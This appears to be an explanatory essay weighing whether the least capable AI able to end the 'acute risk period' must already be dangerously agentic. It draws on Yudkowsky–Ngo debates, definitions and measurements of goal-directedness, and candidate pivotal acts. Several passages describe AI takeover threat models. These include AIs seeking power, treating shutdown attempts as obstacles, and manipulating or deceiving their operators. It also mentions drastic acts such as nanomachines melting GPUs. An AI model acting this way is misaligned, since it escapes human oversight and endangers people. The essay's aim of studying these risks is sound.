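# Whether the weakest AI able to do transformative work must already be dangerously agentic

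## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and reason across roughly the range of subjects that people can, whereas most older systems each handled one task. Many researchers fear that a capable enough AGI with the wrong aims would kill people on a vast scale or take control of the future away from them. One hope is that a developer could use an early system to prevent this, perhaps by working out how to make later systems safe or by inventing technology that stops reckless projects. The developer has room for mistakes if the early system can do this work while still too limited or too narrow to threaten anyone, but has to get the system's aims right beforehand if even the weakest system able to do the work would be lethal with the wrong ones.

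### Why one careful developer is not enough

The acute risk period is the time when some developer could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, also includes the risk of nuclear war in its definition, but the argument about AGI concerns only the danger from AI.

A cautious developer cannot end this period by holding back. The chips that run AI are everywhere and knowledge of how to train it spreads, so others catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), roughly estimates in MIRI's edition of his essay *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can. Building only something harmless does not change this. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not stop the next laboratory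 from building a dangerous AI.

Alignment is getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, or at least not to cause catastrophe. Yudkowsky sets a low bar and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Misalignment here means failure on that scale, rather than a chatbot giving biased answers. It doesn't require malice. High intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a more intelligent system is not necessarily kinder (the "orthogonality" thesis). Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources, more power and nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals have a reason to take the same dangerous steps ("instrumental convergence").

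A pivotal act is a deliberate action, done with the help of AI, that ends the acute risk period. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the term to an article on the website Arbital, which defined it more grandly, as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". In September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why a pivotal act requires AI in written conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher in AI governance, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years, and somebody would have to use that time to stop everyone else from destroying the world. If people could do this without superhuman help, they could do it now, and he knew of no way they could.

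### Four premises

Put in steps, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Ending the acute risk period takes some large task done with AI.
2. No AI that is safe because it is weak can do such a task.
3. The tasks that suffice need strong outcome-directed cognition, which means selecting outputs because of the results the system predicts from them.
4. Such cognition is dangerous by default, that is, unless somebody does special work to make it safe.

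The minimal transformative AI is the least capable AI system that could do a task large enough to end the acute risk period. The argument's conclusion is that this system is already dangerous if misaligned.

Stating the argument as a list of premises makes it look somewhat neater than it is. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* sets out a related case in numbered steps, in response to a question from the philosopher David Chalmers. It begins by acknowledging that the real grounds for the case are many separate lines of evidence, each of which shifts the odds. Numbered steps still make it easier to see where people disagree.

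Some critics reject the argument from the start. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* rejects the arguments for having one team use safe AGI to shut down all the others, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the same writer, adds that a laboratory known to have such a plan would frighten its rivals into racing. A decisive change might instead come from a process involving many parties. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to the concept itself, arguing that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and tempts people towards heroics, which seldom make complex systems safer. Ngo also remarked that the framing "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to work within it for the discussion.

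MIRI has since shifted its efforts to persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications strategy describes this as the most viable path (MIRI, 2024). If governments could impose and maintain a shutdown without AI's help, premise 1 would be false as stated. Premises 2 to 4 would be unaffected and would form part of the case for the shutdown.

The other three premises are meant to rule out a passively safe system that could do the task. A passively safe system is harmless because it is weak or because of how it is built, and doesn't depend on safeguards that must keep working. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its engineers maintain the properties that stop it from melting down. Premise 2 denies that there is a weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Premises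 3 and 4 are meant to rule out a system that is strong enough for the task but lacks whatever makes strength dangerous. Yudkowsky calls outcome-directed cognition "consequentialism", which has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. He thinks, roughly, that a plan for something very hard works only if its many steps all work towards one result, and that a search able to find such plans can find harmful ones too.

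The conclusion is conditional on misalignment, so it does not show that anybody will die. A person could accept all four premises and still think alignment is easy. *An artificially structured argument* claims that if developers take no care, capable systems will steer towards outcomes by default, and that most outcomes they might steer towards favour killing people if an easy and reliable way turns up. It also makes what it calls a "much stronger" claim, that even the most careful developers will probably fail. This last claim is about the difficulty of alignment and is not among the four premises.

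### Two sets of systems

The argument is easier to test when stated in terms of two sets. *T* is the set of AI systems able to do a task that ends the acute risk period, and *D* is the set of systems that would be dangerous if misaligned. The pessimistic conclusion is that the systems in *T* that developers actually reach will also be in *D*. Its opponents hope for a system that is in *T* but not in *D*.

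That hope raises two questions. The first is whether *T* contains anything outside *D*. The second is whether current methods would produce such a system before some developer builds a misaligned member of *D*.

Yudkowsky does not answer no to the first question. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He said his concern was "about what happens first" with methods at all like present machine learning. He gave the example of a system that drives red cars. Someone could in principle design it to be unable to drive blue cars, but training it on red cars would not produce that limitation. The skills are nearly the same, so the first system training produces that can drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones.

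He corrected Ngo on this twice. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI able to solve such problems "will need" a general and flexible search, he objected that almost nothing is necessary across all possible designs. When Ngo wrote that on his view "no training regime" would keep an AI's thinking on the assigned problem, he narrowed the claim to the regimes that developers come up with first, in the months or couple of years before somebody else destroys the world. Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director and moderated the conversations, likewise explained that the safety properties people want are possible but do not come by default, and that they require a mastery of the subject that people may not have time to acquire.

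The two questions need different evidence. A coherent design for a powerful and harmless system answers the first but leaves the second open, because someone still has to build the system in time. What training has produced so far, and in what order, is better evidence for the second.

### Why a single scale of capability misleads

People often discuss this question as if AI capability were a single scale from weak to strong. On such a scale, a system would become useful enough at one level and dangerous at another, and the only question would be which level comes first.

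Real AI systems can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better at that job than any unaided biologist. An imagined system with the abilities of a middling graduate student would be hopeless at it, but could learn a new field from textbooks, make up a concept the field lacks, plan a project over several months and guess what its supervisor will do next. Only this second system could even start to invent a new kind of technology or outwit the supervisor. In a later conversation, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2021), Yudkowsky made much the same point, saying that AlphaFold lacks both the concepts that radical engineering would require and the machinery to invent or use them.

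An AI system has a separate level of ability for each skill, so several systems might count as "the weakest system able to do the task", each missing something different. One might know a great deal of chemistry and almost nothing about people. Another might reason very well for a few days and then lose track of its work, a possibility Ngo raised for AIs whose training never rewarded long-term memory. The optimistic case needs only one such system to be good enough for the task, safe, and possible for developers to build in time.

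Pessimists can grant that an AI may be strong in some abilities and weak in others. They reply that training on hard problems tends to raise many abilities together, whether or not the developer wanted all of them, and that the uneven combinations that would be safe are not the first ones it produces. Much of the dispute depends on how closely abilities rise together under real training methods, which is an empirical question.

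### The positions of 2021 and Soares's two cruxes

MIRI set up chat channels for the conversations of 5 and 8 September 2021, which remain the fullest direct argument between the two views.

Yudkowsky and Soares expected that the first AIs able to end the acute risk period would, by default, solve problems in ways that would also work for taking control of the world. They based this on a distinction between shallow cognition, which recombines many memorised patterns, and deep cognition, which uses general problem-solving methods that carry over to new domains. They considered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shallow. Soares thought that shallow systems would neither kill people nor save them, and that the serious alignment problems would start after a shift to deeper systems. Yudkowsky guessed that less than five years would pass between AGI of roughly human level and AGI that destroys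 the world if someone scales it up. Both acknowledged that shallow systems might surprise them. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to report any one of these points as his main idea. He had dwelt on outcome-directed cognition because other people kept doubting it.

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult, but he doubted that people would have to face that version of the problem. He thought AIs would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods, and he thought research required less of it than conquest did. He also thought people could make up for what an AI lacked, so a less general system might achieve a good deal with their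 help. He started out uncertain about how hard alignment would be and considered a wide range of difficulties possible.

A crux is a point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. On the first day, Soares proposed as a crux whether systems capable of a pivotal act would, without significant alignment work, be using their outputs to steer the future. Ngo accepted it for the pivotal act of doing better alignment research, but not for every pivotal act. At the end of the later conversation, Soares named two cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept. In particular, he asked whether it quickly takes AI from harmless to frightening, and whether the systems people build will acquire it before systems without it have ended the acute risk period. The second was how easy that period is to end, for instance through politics or with harmless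 AI alone. Soares suspected that progress on the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought through governance strategies, and Ngo named concrete governance plans as his next step.

The first crux bears on premises 3 and 4 and the second on premises 1 and 2, but the two are linked. The harder the task, the further developers must push their systems before any of them can do it, and the more likely deep generality is to emerge in the process. If a treaty or a modest AI is enough, deep generality could be as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks and still appear too late to matter. Even a very hard task would not settle the question in his favour if shallow systems can scale far enough to do it.

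## What "dangerously agentic" can mean

Early in his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo admitted that the word "agentic" was "quite underspecified". Premises 3 and 4 have the same problem. In the full sense, a system is dangerously agentic if it can find effective ways to bring about large real-world outcomes and is liable to use them against human wishes. A system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Most of the narrower meanings cover only one of the two conditions, so two people can agree that a system is agentic and still disagree about whether to fear it.

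### Planning, goals and wanting

The least demanding meaning is the ability to make effective plans. Yudkowsky once defined intelligence in roughly these terms, as efficiently finding actions whose outcomes rank high in some order of preference. Such a system needs no feelings, and an observer who looked inside it might not see any searching. In his example, a cat moves differently if the mouse starts somewhere else and still catches the mouse, so the cat as a whole is in effect searching for movements that end with a catch. Yet there may be no single part of its brain that compares options, because past failures have adjusted many parts of the brain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses chess programs to draw a similar distinction between explicit and implicit planning. Some programs plan explicitly, examining a tree of possible moves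 before they play, while a trained neural network can propose a good move instantly because training has built a form of planning into it.

A system can plan without having goals of its own. A navigation app plans a route to whatever address the driver types in. It would have a goal of its own if it kept directing drivers to a place that neither they nor the developers had chosen. Ngo relied on this distinction when he told Yudkowsky that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about real-world outcomes.

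In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares avoids questions about a system's inner life by defining "wanting" behaviourally. An AI "wants" an outcome if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. In this sense, a chess program already wants checkmate to some degree, since it gets there however its opponent moves. Yudkowsky and Soares kept this usage in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they describe the chess engine Stockfish as wanting to win, and argue that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want.

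Soares considers this kind of wanting to be more or less the same thing as the ability to do long tasks in a surprising world. He does not claim that the AI will want what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, so they invented birth control. His definition also leaves open who chooses the target. An AI that stubbornly finishes whatever job its user assigns wants, in Soares's sense, to finish that job, even if the user can assign a different one at any moment.

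### Ambition, awareness and freedom to act

Ngo used "agency" in a more demanding sense, to mean large-scale motivation sustained over long periods. He thought that running a company requires much more agency than mathematics does, because a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation, coherence over long periods and awareness of their own thinking. He attributed human ambition largely to evolution, which shaped people to seek power over one another but hardly at all to do science. He expected training on scientific problems to produce much less ambition.

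*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes agentic planning from strategic awareness. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents the effects of gaining and keeping power over people fairly accurately. Carlsmith's argument for concern requires both, and the ability to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as engineering, persuasion or military strategy. The argument therefore doesn't cover a system that only writes plans, or one that plans brilliantly but has no conception of power.

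A system's freedom to act can change without any change inside the system. Bengio and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. An AI confined to one computer has a few, because its operators read what it writes and may act on it. Internet access adds many more. Even an AI that can act only online has wide freedom to act, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

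Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances, intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge) and goal-directedness (motivated behaviour). Each comes in degrees, and they argue that dangerous agency requires all three. On this account, developers could keep an AI's intelligence and remove the danger by taking away its affordances and goal-directedness, which is the idea behind their proposed Scientist AI.

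### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness sounds like the vaguest of these ideas, but researchers have defined it exactly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that the system pursues a given goal rather than choosing at random. For one choice among *n* options, it is:

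MEG = max over β of [average of log p(choice | β)] − log(1/n)

Here p(choice | β) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the option the system chose. The prediction favours options that serve the goal and is otherwise as random as possible, so each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected score on the goal). When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows the prediction concentrates on the best one. Because the measure uses whichever β predicts best, a system that pursues a goal clumsily still counts as pursuing it. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.

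Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log probability of this prediction, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 50% scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

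MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated walker that had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The walker's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. A perfect walker's score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They also proved a result that is relevant to Ngo's long-term motivations. If a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the outcome occurs.

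Under MEG, a system with fixed responses counts as maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes reveals little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the system has a goal that nobody thought to test for. Finally, computing MEG requires trying out different behaviours in the relevant environment, which no one could safely do for the goal of taking over the world.

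A low score on a task can come from lack of skill as easily as from lack of drive. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score)

A value of 1 means the model used its full ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In spring 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on building towers from a handful of simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block any number of times with an imprecise instrument. They tested the models' measuring skill separately, then used the errors to simulate how well a builder with that skill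 should do.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

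Those models are now old, and current ones may score much higher. The tests still show that a language model can have skill without matching drive, so anyone arguing from intelligence to agency cannot simply assume that the two go together. However, Everitt and colleagues measured only drive towards the goal in the prompt. A model could score poorly because it was pursuing another goal instilled by training, such as keeping its answers short.

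Behaviour may not expose such a goal, because a system with the wrong internal goals could behave well whenever that served them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, so they also examined a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through small mazes one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. From the internal activity they could decode a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was about to make. The useless key looks like a small example of a target that nobody assigned, but a learned association between keys and progress would explain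 the behaviour just as well. Even with access to the internal activity of a small model in a simple maze, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Six test cases

The meanings are easier to tell apart with concrete cases. The chess engine is Stockfish, and the protein-structure predictor is AlphaFold 2. The theorem prover only outputs formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. The hypothetical planner writes plans for situations people describe but does not carry them out. The coding agent is a current language model running in a loop with programming tools and internet access, and the company is an ordinary large firm.

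| Meaning of "agentic" | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | Theorem prover | Hypothetical planner | Coding agent | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes effective plans | On the board | No | Within mathematics | Yes | Yes, mainly in software | Yes |
| Has goals of its own | No | No | No | Not by design | Uncertain | Yes |
| Wants things in the behaviourist sense | Checkmate | No | Proofs, to a degree | Only if people keep consulting it and acting on the answers | A finished task | Profit and survival |
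| Has large-scale motivations over long periods | No | No | No | No | Not usually; its tasks are limited | Yes |
| Plans, acts and understands power | Plans and acts, but has no idea of power | No | No idea of power | May understand power, but does not act | Increasingly | Yes |
| Is free to act | Only by moving pieces | Only through its predictions | Only through its proofs | Only through its readers | Widely | Very widely |
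| Combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness | Only within chess | No | Only within mathematics | Has the intelligence, with few affordances | Yes, in part | Yes |

The chess engine meets the behaviourist test but poses no threat, because it can only get around obstacles on the board. The hypothetical planner might plan better than any human general and still fail most of the other tests.

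Whether the coding agent appears to want anything depends on whether one considers the language model alone or the complete system. The model takes in text and produces more text. The complete system also has a loop, tools and a standing instruction. It runs into errors, finds ways around them and returns to its task, which can look like wanting even if nothing in the model does.

The company meets every definition of agency in the table, yet companies have not disempowered humanity. Carlsmith notes in his report that corporations can do much more than individuals in some respects, but that human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. To be lethal, something that meets these definitions must also be strong enough to overcome the people who would stop it, and different enough from them to want to.

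### Does the argument change its meaning halfway?

According to premise 3, the decisive tasks need strong outcome-directed cognition, which is dangerous by default according to premise 4. The argument works only if "strong outcome-directed cognition" means the same thing in both premises, and a critic can argue that it doesn't.

If "dangerously agentic" means being able to make effective plans, premise 3 looks right, since inventing a radically new technology requires choosing steps for their expected results. But premise 4 no longer looks obvious, because the hypothetical planner has this ability and uses it only to write.

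If "dangerously agentic" instead means having large ambitions and pursuing them for years, premise 4 becomes easy to believe, because instrumental convergence gives such a system a reason to seek power. Premise 3, however, loses its support. Designing a machine takes a lot of planning about the machine, but it's not clear why the designer must also have ambitions for the world in which people will use it.

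Definitions that require the system to act have a similar problem. An AI that carries out its own plans, understands power and has the wrong objectives is plainly dangerous. But it takes a further argument to show that transformative work requires the AI itself to act, because people could build a machine from an AI's drawings.

Of these meanings, behaviourist wanting seems the most likely to make both premises true. Soares connects it both to success at long tasks and to resisting shutdown, because an AI that is good at getting round every obstacle will treat people trying to switch it off as one more obstacle. Critics of his post replied that his definition covers both AIs that users can redirect with a new instruction and AIs that nobody can redirect. An AI that users can redirect still wants things in Soares's sense, but it is much less clear that it will fight them. The other kind is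 clearly dangerous, but the need to do long tasks does not show that an AI must be like this. A later review below the post adds that an AI could want to finish a task but want more strongly to act with integrity, as people often do. So none of these meanings makes both premises true without further argument.

### The reply that effective search is itself the danger

Yudkowsky replies that the danger comes from a strong, effective search over outcomes, whatever the system "wants" and however it searches. He asks people to picture a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine has no ambitions or feelings, and it emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips, even if they also lead to the deaths of its operators. Some very effective plans kill people, and a search that is good enough at finding effective plans will find those plans too.

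He therefore thinks that having people read a plan before anyone acts on it offers little protection. He told Ngo that if a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, having people retype the DNA sequences into an email is not obviously safer than letting the system send them straight to a laboratory. He conceded that a planner confined to hypothetical situations would be somewhat less dangerous, but thought that training might not produce one, and that such a planner would become very dangerous if somebody described the actual world to it.

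This reply answers the charge of changing meanings, because under premise 3 the task requires strong search over real-world outcomes, and under premise 4 that same search is dangerous. But the time machine in the story is lethal partly because it ranks its outputs by paperclips alone and because its outputs take effect. A planner might instead rank plans much lower if they involve hurting or deceiving people, and a person might read its plans and reject them before they take effect. The strength of the search doesn't determine how a planner ranks its plans or whether they take effect. Premise 4 is therefore best read as a prediction that the first systems strong enough for the task will rank plans badly enough, and have enough influence on the world, to be lethal.

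The part about influence seems likely to come true. Bengio and colleagues, who want to build an AI that is not an agent, acknowledge that someone could turn it into one by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. Developers already do much the same with language models, because a system that does a job is worth more than one that describes how to do it. The main disagreement is over how the first sufficiently strong systems will rank their plans. Defining agency more carefully won't resolve it, because the answer depends on what else training instils in a system besides the ability to do very hard tasks.

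## Tasks proposed for an AI that would end the period of acute risk

How much ability an AI needs depends on the task. Premise 3 is a claim about every task that would end the acute risk period, so judging it requires a list of candidates. For each candidate, it helps to know what the AI would have to produce, why people can't produce it themselves, and what else someone could do with the same knowledge.

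### Disabling the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example is to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. He does not advocate this. When he first discussed it with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align but is also outside the "Overton window", the range of policies people treat as respectable. The GPU example lets him discuss how much power is required without defending his real proposal. He later called it a mild overestimate of that power, because if it were not, melting GPUs would be the easiest sufficient task and he would have to recommend it. The estimate is hard to check because he has not named the easier act.

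The AI would have to output a working design for the machines and a way to make the first ones, which nobody knows how to build. Ordinary sabotage would miss too many chips. By one estimate, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 10% of Iran's uranium centrifuges, whereas a pivotal act has to reach nearly all the chips, including those in secret or well-guarded places. The machines would also need some way to tell a GPU from everything else. The AI would need to know a great deal of physics, chemistry and engineering, and somebody with the same knowledge could build machines that attack people.

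Melting every chip once might not be enough, either. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, which appeared after OpenAI released GPT-5, argues that the idea gives too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power. It also raises the question of what would stop people from building new chips. To prevent that, the machines would have to stay active for years, or whoever released them would need lasting control over the chip factories. A government might also seize the AI as soon as the act began.

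*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* lists other ways a developer could try to shut down competitors: hacking their computers, running mass media campaigns to have them closed by legal means, and threatening them until they stop. None of these requires new physics, but a misaligned AI could use each of the skills involved for its own purposes.

### Emulated brains, smarter people and an AI limited to biology

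Some people who think a pivotal act is necessary would prefer a less destructive one, in which AI helps create emulations, computer models of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to think as those people do. Thousands of copies of the best available thinkers, running much faster than living people, could monitor AI projects around the world and step in before a dangerous one succeeded. The AI would have to produce a method of scanning brains, a model of neurons accurate enough to reproduce a mind, and probably faster computers. The neuroscience may be the hardest part, since nobody can yet scan a whole human brain in the necessary detail.

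Emulated people would already have human values, so developers would not have to work out how to instil them. But a scan good enough for an emulation might also reveal how the brain learns and reasons, and somebody could use this to build a brain-like AI without human values. Sceptics also doubt that emulations would arrive in time. An AI that can do the neuroscience needed for emulation may already be well beyond human ability in other respects.

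Another proposal is to make living people more intelligent, in the hope that they would then solve alignment or govern AI more wisely. The gain would have to be large; an expensive treatment that added five IQ points would not be enough. The AI might identify which genetic variants that affect intelligence to change, and find a safe way to change hundreds of them at once, which current medicine cannot do. This requires knowledge of genetics and brain development, and methods for delivering genes into human cells can also be used to make harmful viruses.

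The main problem is that a child born with the improvements would need about 20 years to become a researcher, far longer than Yudkowsky expected the leading developers to have. Enhancement at birth could help only if something else held AI back for a generation. Some people who used to look for AI-enabled pivotal acts now recommend halting AI first and enhancing people afterwards.

An AI limited to biology could do much of this work without knowing anything about computers or human motives. It would output genes, proteins or treatments, drawing on more data than any biologist could absorb. But most biological achievements, such as a cure for cancer, would not end the acute risk period, because they would not stop a reckless AI laboratory. A biology AI could end the period only indirectly, for instance through human enhancement.

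Limiting what the AI knows would make it much less able to deceive anyone, though people could still use its knowledge to design a pathogen. Yudkowsky sees some merit in such restrictions. He told Ngo that the first alignment method to work in practice, if there is one, would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about topics that it doesn't need and that are close to dangerous inventions. He also thought it less dangerous to have an AI engineer nanosystems than to have it write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. By that standard, a biology AI is among the safer candidates, but biology may not be enough to end the period of acute risk.

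### Monitoring, computer security and persuasion

Monitoring all AI projects requires less invention. An AI could search chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and data-centre records for signs of a forbidden training run. It would need to know how people train AI and how they might hide a training run. Its owner could use a similar system to spy on people for other reasons. Human inspectors would be too slow to read everything. They also lack permission to look, and better software cannot solve that problem.

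Ngo thought tracking computing power had become a promising way to influence AGI development. Before modern machine learning, he said, better algorithms seemed to matter far more than hardware, so international limits on computing did not seem an obvious option. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where people could design efficient controls only after they knew the details of uranium enrichment.

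*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Critch leaves open whether this would be enough. AI would improve security by finding and repairing flaws in far more software than people can check, but an AI that can find these flaws could also use them to break in.

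In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He complained that only their vagueness makes some proposals sound less frightening than "burn all GPUs". Another commenter pointed out that a pulse device would probably resemble a missile with a small warhead, and wondered whether a system based in the United States would fire at a suspected rogue AI in China.

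Yudkowsky also asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs would rewrite the world's software to withstand even attacks on hardware. One such attack is Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. The same commenter replied that engineers can already make systems effectively impossible to hack by fixing the code permanently, refusing outside programs and using the majority result from several separate computers. This works for a satellite, but a detector for rogue AI has to take in complicated data from suspect machines and receive regular updates, and either could let an attacker in. Modest AI might therefore secure many devices but not the detector, on which the plan depends. Even perfect security would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous AI on its own computers.

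Persuading governments could require very little of an AI or a great deal, depending on the method. Critch expected companies to develop surprising capabilities before AGI, which they could demonstrate to influential people who had not believed them possible. This evidence consists of what the AI does in a test, so people cannot supply it unaided, but the AI doesn't need to know anything about politics. An AI that wrote arguments capable of winning over unwilling governments would have to know a lot about what moves people, and could use that knowledge to manipulate its operators. Yudkowsky was scornful of milder attempts at persuasion, writing in 2022 that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to post scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

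### The case that no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts starts with the observation that nobody has ended the acute risk period already. Other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. To break this deadlock, an AI would have to do something that those people could not work out themselves and were not close to working out. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to do this is too capable to be passively safe. He adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without success, and that there was never any reason to expect one to exist.

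He also argues that an AI can learn a skill through millions of low-stakes attempts, but it couldn't practice destroying the world's chips this way, because people would notice the first few failures. It would therefore have to succeed at something very unlike its practice tasks, and an ability that generalizes that far is unlikely to stay within the task.

A single task that would end the period of acute risk, and that an AI could do without being dangerously agentic, would refute the claim. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pivotal act consisted only of formal proofs or only of pattern recognition, work on it would immediately become the most important line of research.

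The argument is weakest where it moves from "people cannot do this" to "this takes thinking that people are not close to". People fail to do things for many other reasons, including a lack of time, money, staff or permission.

### Speed, cost and numbers

Suppose a treaty covers ten million AI chips, each of which generates ten records a day, and a trained inspector needs one minute to check a record. Checking them all would take more than 200,000 inspectors working eight hours a day. Hiring that many people would cost too much, but an AI no cleverer than one inspector could do the job, and people understand every step of the work.

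Yudkowsky responds to this kind of argument by saying that quantity often isn't what is missing. He told Ngo that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a million. A million physicians of that time would have failed as surely as one, because none of them had the necessary concepts. Numbers and speed therefore help most with tasks that competent people could do in small pieces, such as reading records or looking for known kinds of software flaw, and much less with tasks that need an idea nobody has had.

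In a later conversation with Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that did good science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He could not rule this out, but he would have been very surprised by it.

Ngo thought people could make up for what an AI lacks. He expected early AIs to create great wealth and useful scientific advances, and the world to take AGI more seriously as a result. If he was right, what people could do in 2021 is a poor guide to what they could do with the help of weaker AI. Yudkowsky doubted that narrow AI would change the world so much. He thought laws would keep it out of work such as housebuilding and medicine, and that companies would settle for easy profits in less regulated businesses.

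This reply creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's own argument, because if the obstacle is permission, a more intelligent AI helps mainly by acting without it, as the machines that melt GPUs would. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary and any realistic plan uses some of each. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a laboratory acting alone, since a small company might have no weak pivotal act available while a group of powerful governments had several, because governments can order inspections and close data centres.

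### Many modest steps

Critch accepts that nothing passively safe could let one actor end the acute risk period alone, and takes this as a reason for no single actor to try. Critch instead favors a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each make part of the change. One might design the pulse emitters while others install them in their own territory. Critch considers this safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because it is less alarming than one laboratory's plan, but does not predict that it will succeed.

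Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk through several contributions, none of them decisive alone. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned AIs, and use up "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

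Modest steps can end the period of acute risk, but only if new ones keep coming and reduce the risk faster than improving AI raises it. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year, to use an invented figure, the chance of getting through 20 years would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A single reform that cut the risk to 1% a year would raise this to 82%, but the chance of getting through a century would still be only 37%. If new measures instead halved the risk every year, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the chance that the catastrophe never happened would be about 81%.

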